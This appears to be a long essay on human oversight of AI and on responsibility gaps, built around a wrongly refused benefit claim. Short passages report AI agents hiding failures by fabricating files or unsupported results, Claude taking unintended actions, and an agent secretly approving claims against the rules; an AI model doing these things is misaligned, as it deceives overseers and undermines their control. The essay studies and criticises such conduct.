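The companies that build language models already set limits on how much initiative the models should take. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants the models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

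According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the foundation of the updated Model Spec is faithfulness to human intent. The other four values are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The update also includes the principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026).

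OpenAI also limits the goals its models may adopt. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that they should not autonomously pursue the goal of benefiting humanity. For instance, a model working for the benefits agency should not secretly approve invalid claims because it thinks the law is too harsh. It could point out the hardship or refuse to help with something seriously wrong.

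Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives more weight to the model's own ethical judgement but reaches a similar limit. For now, it asks Claude to prioritise not undermining legitimate human oversight over its other values. Claude may object or decline to take part, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction. Anthropic's concern is that imperfect training could give a model mistaken values without the model noticing. This is close to Neth's worry about a machine with strange initial beliefs, and it explains why Anthropic does not want Claude to accept correction only when it agrees. Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

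OpenAI asks its models to use judgement in serving what people intend, while Anthropic hopes its models will have good values of their own and asks them to accept oversight in case they do not. The difference may hardly show in routine work. It would matter more if a principal gave a lawful but cruel instruction, since Anthropic's approach gives the model more room to refuse on grounds of conscience, though neither company wants a model to take control of the outcome.

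Written principles largely leave the model to decide when to ask, which is the hardest question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers. If so, they teach a model little about difficult cases. A more useful example would give the model good reasons both to act and to ask, as with an urgent payment that its user probably wants but has not authorised.

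A model may also fail to follow even clear principles. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. This is a reason to keep some limits outside the system, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, for example by letting only an official's account issue a refusal.

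## What human oversight requires and how it fails

If only an official's account can issue a refusal, the system cannot send one by itself, but the official can still approve a whole day's refusals without opening a file. Whether human oversight protects the roofer depends on what the reviewer can notice and change, and when.

### Approval, monitoring and later review

With approval before each action, the system drafts a refusal, which goes out only after an official agrees. With monitoring, the system sends its own letters while an official watches its decisions live and can hold a letter or stop the system. With review afterwards, an official examines decisions that have already taken effect and can reverse them.

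Approval can stop a wrongful refusal before it reaches the roofer, but it takes time for every claim. If 1,000 proposed refusals arrive each week and two officials have 37 hours each to review them, they have less than four and a half minutes for each file, including the roofer's, which has 140 pages.

Monitoring needs fewer people, but the official has to spot a bad decision among many ordinary ones before the letter goes out. A later reviewer can spend an afternoon on one file and compare it with fifty similar ones, which may expose a fault that nobody could see in a single claim. But by then the roofer may have gone months without income.

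### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives her no such power, and neither does an office that ignores her objections.
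- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted may lack self-control, and so may someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions might meet the other conditions and use his position to override high rankings for applicants of colour.

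Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible, which matters when deciding who is to blame for a bad decision.

Working conditions can strengthen or weaken human oversight. An official with seconds to respond may not have time to understand a warning, or even to intervene. A duty to explain her decisions may make her more careful, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may let a doubtful refusal through. People in badly designed jobs sometimes override correct outputs to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, suggests that more satisfying work could encourage the right intentions, though it would not stop someone with a conflict of interest.

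The conditions are deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is enough, because a factory robot and a benefits system call for different amounts. This vagueness makes them more useful for finding faults in an arrangement than for certifying that it works. Epistemic access may also become harder to achieve as systems improve, since organisations often buy a system because it judges better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

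### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties for high-risk systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

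The table compares Article 14 with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose.

| Condition | What the system must enable the overseer to do | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system safely | Whether her manager will back her |
| Epistemic access | Understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output | Whether she has time to read the file |
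| Self-control | Remain aware of automation bias | Whether awareness helps her resist it |
| Fitting intentions | Nothing specific | Whether her targets reward quick approval |

Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have a separate duty that fills some of these gaps. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). An agency that gave its officials four minutes per file would struggle to show that it had given them the necessary support.

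Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so monitoring a system with the power to stop it could be enough. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

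None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates depend on the kind of system:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit and eligibility for public benefits.
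- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, listed in Annex I.

Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the roofer's agency started using its system in 2026 and never changed its design significantly, he might not have the protection of Article 14 until then.

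The delay arose because the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the detailed technical standards the EU had requested for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then and the rest were still in development.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

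A law can require an agency to appoint a competent overseer, but automation may gradually make her less competent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever they could not automate. The operator has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which demands more skill than routine work. But she used to learn and maintain that skill by doing the routine work, which the machine now does.

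A human overseer who no longer runs a process by hand loses track of it. When an alarm sounds, she has to work out under pressure what someone running the process would already know. For example, an official who reads benefits claims all day might remember that one hospital's letters often leave out the second page. She would have less chance to learn this if she saw only the cases the system flagged as doubtful.

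The problem may stay hidden for years because the first supervisors of an automated system learned by doing the job themselves. Their successors won't have had that practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. An agency that counts the salaries it saves should therefore subtract the cost of keeping some officials in practice.

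### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Even a skilled official may accept a wrong recommendation because a machine made it, a tendency called automation bias. Sterz and colleagues explain that this is especially likely when a system is reliable, because people can then reasonably turn their attention to other work. If nothing bad happens for a while, they can slip into what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

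The order in which the benefits official sees information also affects her judgement. A judge who sees a high risk score before forming a view of the defendant is more likely to conclude that the defendant is dangerous, and to notice evidence that fits the score. If the official first reads "fit for desk work", she may pay less attention to the physiotherapist's remark about sitting.

AI agents also make oversight harder by constantly asking for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people answer so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

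A high approval rate does not prove fatigue, though. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its actions, but most of those actions may be harmless. Suppose a benefits system drafts 1,000 letters, of which 990 are correct. An official who catches every mistake will approve 99% of the letters, and one who reads none of them will approve 100%. To tell these officials apart, the agency needs to know how many errors each one missed.

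### Whether working with AI erodes skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

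Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the introduction of AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With the software on, the rate was 25.3%, no better than before the centres introduced it.

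But the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not, so something else may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and the doctors may have been busier.

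Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start. This could partly be chance, since an unusually good three months is often followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, treats the result as an early signal, which seems right.

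"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word, because doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI made them less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. If attention was the problem, it might recover faster than a lost skill.

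A later Norwegian trial is consistent with this. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. It measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more.

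| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly worse after the researchers removed the software. However, the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, and some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

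Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm may therefore fade once people stop using AI. This is only partly reassuring for a benefits agency, whose officials would keep using the system. Both studies also measured how well doctors examined patients without AI, so neither tested people as overseers.

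An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre asked whether lost skill would matter if AI led to more cancers being detected. One answer is that an unsupervised, biased system could make mistakes on a massive scale. Skill loss is therefore most worrying where an organisation relies on people to catch the machine's errors or take over when it fails.

### When a human check legitimises a flawed system

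Oversight that does not work can be worse than none if it leads people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. Ben Green, who studies technology policy, made this argument after analysing 41 policy documents from around the world. Sterz and colleagues report that many of these documents restrict decisions made by machines alone or emphasise human discretion.

Green argues that policies that require human oversight let an agency use a risky algorithm on the promise that a person will catch its errors. Evidence suggests that people often cannot do this reliably. The requirement then leaves the risk in place while making the algorithm look safe, so the agency does not have to show that the algorithm is good enough to use. It can also direct blame at the official who signed off on the decision.

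In 2014, Poland's job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three groups. A person's group determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but the digital rights foundation Panoptykon reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. It attributed this to a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The government abandoned the scheme in 2019 after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against parts of it.

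The reasons staff rarely changed the software's results are more damaging than the low rate of changes, which does not by itself prove that the software was often wrong. Staff who lacked time and feared their supervisors would probably have left a result alone even when it was wrong. They formally had causal power, but the office discouraged them from using it.

Green would shift the burden of proof to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. Defenders of oversight can correctly point out that operators sometimes catch automated errors, and that training and better design can help. This supports Green's demand for testing, and would count against him only if he wanted to abolish human checks without replacing them.

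### How overseeing agents may weaken the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal, judge each request for permission and foresee what might go wrong later. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, messages and records of its actions faster than she can read them. She starts to take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that a fluent answer is correct. As she examines less of the work, she understands it less and finds it harder to intervene.

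A tired user's weaker judgement could then affect the system. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, she rewards the system for producing confident but shallow summaries each time she accepts one. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop and do not claim to have measured it in a deployed system.

Their remedies fall into six groups. The examples from the benefits office are illustrations.

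| Remedy | Example in the benefits office | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The official records her own view before seeing the system's | It slows her down, and users may dislike it |
| Decision design | She approves refusals but not routine requests for records | Someone must decide in advance what is routine |
| Behavioural monitoring | The agency plants known errors and records which ones she catches | It is a form of workplace surveillance |
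| Training and exercises | She decides some claims each week without the system | It uses up time that automation saved |
| Workload and scheduling | She takes enforced breaks and rotates between tasks | The agency may need more staff |
| Role design | She has no target for the number of claims closed | The agency gives up some speed |

Planted errors are particularly useful because they measure the share of errors a reviewer catches, which can't be worked out from an approval rate. Suppose the agency adds 50 faulty refusals to an official's work over several months, with a block to stop them being posted, and she catches 15. Her detection rate is 30%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 19% to 44%. The agency needs this rate to work out whether her review removes more errors than it adds. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or she may learn to recognise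 them.

Critics could say that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as its plan unfolds. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records would help, but not that they would solve the problem. A tired official may not read an explanation, and a wrong explanation can mislead her. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the idea that alignment, meaning training AI to act as people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Nobody has shown that it can, and training that relies on approvals from inattentive people may reward the wrong behaviour.

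The evidence does not yet establish that overseeing AI agents damages people's judgement. Much of it comes from programmers' own accounts or from people using AI for other tasks, such as writing essays, and the two colonoscopy studies have conflicting results. Researchers would need to follow overseers for months to settle the question. But the argument that current designs give overseers too little help does not depend on lasting damage, because an official with too much to read will miss things even on her first day.

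### Stepping in when it matters

Others argue that approving every step is a poor use of human attention, and that good oversight means someone can step in when a serious mistake is about to happen. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to work roughly this way. The four conditions are compatible with this view, since a person can have causal power, the ability to change an outcome, without using it every few minutes.

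Monitoring can also reveal faults that case-by-case approval misses. Suppose the share of back-injury claims that the system refuses jumps from 40% to 60% in the week after an update. An official who approves letters one at a time might find each refusal plausible, but someone watching the totals would see the jump at once and could stop all back-injury refusals until the software company had investigated.

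The weakness of this view is that the official has to recognise when to intervene. Bainbridge's argument applies here, because a person who rarely intervenes gets little practice at it. An agent may also hide its failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents did so by fabricating files or reporting results they could not support. A stop button is also of little use if the harm is done before anyone can press it.

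A power to intervene therefore requires enough time between a decision and its effects, a warning that does not depend on the agent's own account of its work, and an overseer who has practised taking over. For example, the agency could hold letters for two days before posting them and run drills in which officials have to find and stop a faulty batch.

With these in place, monitoring is enough for the routine tasks the system may do by itself. Refusals still need approval from an official who has time to read the file, because a wrongful refusal may look like a correct one on a list. The dispute is partly about which actions are serious enough to need approval, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves want to reserve people's attention for decisions that require human judgement.

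### Helping overseers find errors

Sterz and colleagues cite work in which people became better at recognising a system's errors after training that exposed them to such errors. Requiring people to think about a case before making a final decision also seems to reduce the influence of the system's answer, though they like the system less. Studies have had inconsistent results, so an agency should test a method on its own staff before relying on it.

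Another approach is for the system to narrow the choice to a set of answers constructed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system acts on the answer if the set contains only one, and a person chooses if it contains several. On certain tasks, people and systems together were more accurate when the person could choose only from this set. A benefit claim like the roofer's has only two basic outcomes, so the method would mostly amount to sending doubtful claims to an official.

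Giving people a real choice also affects how they see their role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those with one. This does not show that choice helps people find errors, but it suggests that an official who can only click "approve" may stop feeling responsible for the outcome.

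Software can also help with oversight. A checking program could compare every draft refusal with the documents it cites and flag any that left out a medical finding. It would check the last letter as thoroughly as the first, and the official could spend her time on the flagged letters. But a checker built on a similar model may miss the same errors as the first system, and an official who sees the same result from two programs may be even less inclined to check the letter herself. Someone still has to test the checker, including on letters it did not flag.

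The roofer may be better able than any of them to find the mistake. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) observes that work on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who operates a system instead of the person it affects. Ji wants that person to have room to understand, question and reshape the decision. Before refusing the roofer's claim, the agency could send him a short summary of the evidence and ask what is wrong or missing. He would not need to understand the software to point out that it had left out how long he can sit.

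## Who is responsible for a decision a machine made

Suppose the agency never asks the roofer what is missing. The system overlooks the physiotherapist's remark and refuses the claim, and the roofer loses his home before he wins his appeal. If an official had ignored the remark, the roofer would know whom to blame. But no official read the file, and if Johnson is right that computers cannot be moral agents, it makes no sense to blame the system. That leaves the people who built, bought and ran it, and none of them had heard of him.

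### When someone deserves blame

Philosophers disagree about what moral responsibility is, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts share three conditions. The person must have had some control over the outcome, been able to foresee that harm might result, and acted freely. A driver lacks control if a stranger has cut her brakes, a nurse cannot foresee the harm if a drug is mislabelled and she has no reason to check it, and a clerk does not act freely if he opens a safe at gunpoint.

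When a system refuses a claim, several people can offer excuses. The official on duty had no control over the refusal because she would see the claim only on appeal. The programmer did not know that the system would skip a remark in the file, and the manager who bought the system relied on the programmer. An official who refuses a claim without opening the file has none of these excuses.

This difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of many hands, is older than AI. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave six cancer patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a confusing display, exaggerated claims about reliability and a weak response to accident reports. One operator had learned to ignore the machine's cryptic error messages because most of them did not concern patient safety.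 Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person, since each failure might have been harmless without the others. But several people could have acted differently, and each may deserve part of the blame.

An excuse can also weaken as people gain experience with a technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he expected. Few people had seen a worm at the time, so it was debatable whether he had been negligent. Nobody would accept the same excuse today. Similarly, an agency that automated refusals in 2015 might have had an excuse that an agency doing so now lacks.

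### Machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines create a deeper problem than the problem of many hands. Ordinarily, he says, whoever controls a machine is responsible for it. The manufacturer describes how the machine will behave, and whoever uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because a user cannot plan for that.

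Sometimes neither the operator nor the programmer is at fault. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns from video images which ground is easy to cross. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician has given no bad command. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the mistake came from experience the vehicle gained on Mars.

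Matthias traces this loss of control through the history of programming. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct a faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly, so people can only test it and watch what it does. A system that uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, may keep learning after it is put to use, and it then has to make mistakes to improve. His example is a group of lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. If they leave an executive waiting for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, the manufacturer could not have predicted this, even if it could prove that average waiting times would eventually become as short as possible.

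The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although no one meets the conditions for it. Matthias thinks society could avoid such gaps by giving up learning machines, but won't. He also thinks it would be unjust to blame people for what they could not control. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has used a similar argument against autonomous weapons.

Matthias's argument works best for machines that learn while in use. If the software company changes the benefits system only twice a year, the agency could have taken the version that refused the roofer and tested it beforehand on old files, including files with physiotherapy notes.

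Matthias is also too quick to conclude that nobody is responsible for a particular mistake if nobody could predict it. In the earlier example, 50 of the system's 410 refusals were wrong. An agency that has measured this knows that about 50 people will be wrongly refused, even though it can't say which ones. Matthias considers such figures in a footnote and answers that a statistic is not a guarantee against errors. That is true, but people can be to blame without knowing whom they will harm, as a man who fires into a crowd is.

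This reply doesn't account for every harm. Suppose the agency tested the system thoroughly, found that it made fewer mistakes than officials did, and offered a quick appeal. Its decision to use the system may have been reasonable, and nobody else did anything wrong. The roofer still lost his home through an oversight that would have been careless if a person had made it.

### Four gaps instead of one

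The roofer might want more than someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that there are at least three responsibility gaps besides the one Matthias described.

| Gap | What goes missing | Example in the benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Culpability** | Someone whom people can fairly blame for a wrong | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
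| **Moral accountability** | People's ability to explain their own conduct to one another | The official who signed the letter cannot tell the roofer why |
| **Public accountability** | A public body's ability to explain and justify its decisions to citizens | The agency cannot explain its refusals because the company keeps its method secret |
| **Active responsibility** | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and are able and willing to do it | The company leaves safety to the agency, and the agency leaves it to the company |

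A culpability gap matters partly because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful. Victims may also go without compensation or look for a scapegoat.

Moral accountability is less threatening than blame. Patients ask for it when they want to know why their doctor suspects cancer. A doctor who relies on a system whose reasoning neither she nor its designers can follow may have done nothing wrong and still be unable to answer. In public bodies, the failure to explain a decision often has an organisational cause. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of American welfare systems, in which private contractors could not or would not explain why their software had failed.

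Active responsibility concerns the future. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public by making life more comfortable, and that limiting its harm to people's privacy or political freedom is not her job. She does not know her obligations. Other people know their obligations but cannot meet them, perhaps because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. An official with four minutes for each file is in this position.

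Closing one gap does not necessarily close the others. The agency might explain the refusal in full and show that nobody was to blame, or it might dismiss a negligent manager and never tell the roofer what went wrong. Software that could explain its own decisions would help with accountability, but an explanation given months later does not mean that anyone could have foreseen the mistake.

Blame also does not always require such software. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think people can blame a manager for putting a vehicle on public roads when she knows that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, however opaque the vehicle is.

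### Whether anyone is really blameless

The manager's case suggests an argument that responsibility gaps never occur, or are at least rare. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which an autonomous system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for what it did. He then imagines an engineer who deploys a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to identify or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. Its autonomy does not excuse her, because deploying it this way was negligent. She would be even more clearly to blame if she had known that the risk was high, or had wanted the vehicle to hurt someone.

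Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only when everybody has taken due care. People who worry about such gaps must therefore identify conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but becomes blameless because the machine is autonomous. He doubts they have done so, but does not rule out that such cases exist.

Johannes Himmelreich denies that responsibility gaps exist, but he offers a test for identifying a possible one. As Königs reports it, a gap requires that nobody is responsible for what the machine did, although a person who had done the same thing would have been. The case of the careful agency seems to meet this test. An official who skipped the physiotherapist's remark would be at fault, but the system cannot be, and the agency took every reasonable precaution. Königs objects that the test depends on which person one imagines. An official who skipped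 the remark out of laziness would be to blame, but one who missed it because two pages had stuck together would not. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but the case is still a possible gap, because most people would want to know which kind of official the system resembled, and that question has no answer.

In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne objects that Königs asks engineers to do something impossible. He argues that the maker of a truly autonomous machine has no say in its particular decisions and cannot foresee or limit them, just as parents cannot control their adult children. But Champagne means autonomy "in its strict free-will-like version", and he accepts that nobody has yet built a machine that has it. The benefits system has only operational autonomy. Its developers can measure how often it fails on particular kinds of claim, and the agency can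 stop it from sending letters.

Königs also argues that responsibility gaps would do little harm if they did occur. The main fear is that people who escape blame will stop being careful, but on his account careless people can still be blamed, so they still have a reason to take care. Champagne replies that a gap is bad by definition, much as a calamity is. His point is less decisive than he suggests, because even if every gap is bad to some degree, the agency still has to compare it with the harm of keeping officials who make more mistakes.

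Königs's reply is weak because it relies on a standard of due care that hardly exists yet. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who also play down the problem, compare AI with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though their engineers did everything they should have, and society accepts this if the risk was as low as technology allowed and no individual bore too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers have long-established standards for bridges, while people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI. They also warn against leaving the standard to technical experts, who may honestly believe they did enough. Courts used to rely on doctors' opinions to decide whether another doctor had been negligent, but have become more willing to find such opinions unreasonable. The roofer has just as much interest in who decides how many wrongful refusals are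 acceptable.

Daniel Tigard rejects the gap for a different reason in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies, so they could respond to a machine's bad conduct by correcting the machine. Floridi and Sanders similarly suggest modifying or deleting badly behaved systems. These measures could protect later claimants but would not make amends to the roofer, and the agency might even present a software update as an apology.

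Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have argued that a person could fill the gap by agreeing in advance to take the blame for whatever a machine does. The volunteer would then have a strong reason to insist on safety, provided she had the power to do so. If she lacked that power, the agency would only be paying her to be its scapegoat. She may also not deserve the blame she agreed to take.

### Meaningful human control on the benefit claim

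If responsibility gaps arise because nobody has enough control, designers could try to ensure that someone does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines meaningful human control as control strong enough that a system's behaviour responds to human reasons and can be traced to a person who understands it. This does not always require a person at the controls, and having one is not enough if all she does is press a button when a light comes on.

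Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, applying it to systems made up of people and machines. On that theory, a person has the control that responsibility requires if her actions come from a process that responds to reasons and is her own. A man with agoraphobia may see that someone in the street needs his help and still be unable to leave his house. His mind causes his behaviour, but he lacks this kind of control because the behaviour does not respond to his reasons.

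**Tracking** requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must do so across a range of circumstances, including some that have not occurred. For example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and appeared to do it perfectly, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

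The agency could test whether the system tracks the relevant facts by changing one detail at a time. If the physiotherapist had written that the roofer could sit for four hours instead of twenty minutes, the case for refusing him would be stronger, and the system's assessment should change. If the same letter came from a different hospital, the assessment should stay the same. A system that reacts to the hospital's name but not to the sitting time is relying on an irrelevant detail and missing a relevant one.

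The software need not do all the tracking. If an official reliably catches what it misses, the two may satisfy the condition together. The agency can also simplify the software's environment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars separate lanes if they cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, the agency could keep claims with handwritten notes out of the software.

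**Tracing** concerns the people behind the system. Responsibility for a drunk driver's crash goes back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving, even if he could not control the car by the time he hit someone. For a machine, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person involved in its design or use who can understand what the system can do, how it may affect people, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

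A system can fail this condition even if everyone means well. Suppose the company's engineers know that the software handles physiotherapy notes badly but assume that officials will check them. The officials know that they answer for refusals but think the software reads every note. No one both knows about the problem and feels responsible for the refusals. The agency could close this gap before any harm occurs by giving a named manager the company's test results, the training to interpret them and the authority to suspend the system.

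The tracking condition is weakest on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. In their example, a commander carries out an unlawful attack using a weapon that the commander knows cannot comply with the laws of war. If the agency's director wanted to save money by refusing valid claims, a system that did so efficiently would likewise be under his control. People could then blame him, which is an advantage, but the roofer would be no better off. Anyone who says the system should respond to the law instead is making a moral judgment that the condition does not supply.

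Tracing has a different weakness, because naming a manager who understands the system helps only if she can also change it. Even a well-informed manager with a well-tested system will sometimes oversee a mistake that nobody can be blamed for failing to prevent. Meaningful human control can make such blameless harms rarer but cannot eliminate them.

### Whether some gaps are welcome

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher argues that people should sometimes want a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option wrongs or fails someone, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two dying patients. She may tell herself that the answer was obvious, make the choice and live with it, or pass it to somebody else, who then carries the burden. Danaher suggests that a machine could take over the choice with less burden on people, provided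 they accept that nobody is to blame for the result.

The doctor would feel real relief, and few people think she deserves to suffer for a choice she could not avoid. But someone has to decide whether the machine will favour the younger patient, the sicker one or the one who arrived first. That person faces the tragic choice in a more general form, and probably with less distress, because she will never meet the patients. The argument would be more convincing if whoever sets the rule had to defend it in public.

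It also does not apply to most consequential decisions. The law entitled the roofer to the benefit and the system made a mistake, so his claim involved no tragic choice. An institution has an interest in describing its mistakes as hard choices, so it should not decide when a responsibility gap is welcome.

### The moral crumple zone

When it is unclear who is responsible for a machine's decision, people tend to blame whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

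Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2018 crash in Arizona that shows how this can happen. An Uber test car in automated mode, with an operator on board, struck and killed a pedestrian after a failure in its sensing system. Prosecutors charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber.

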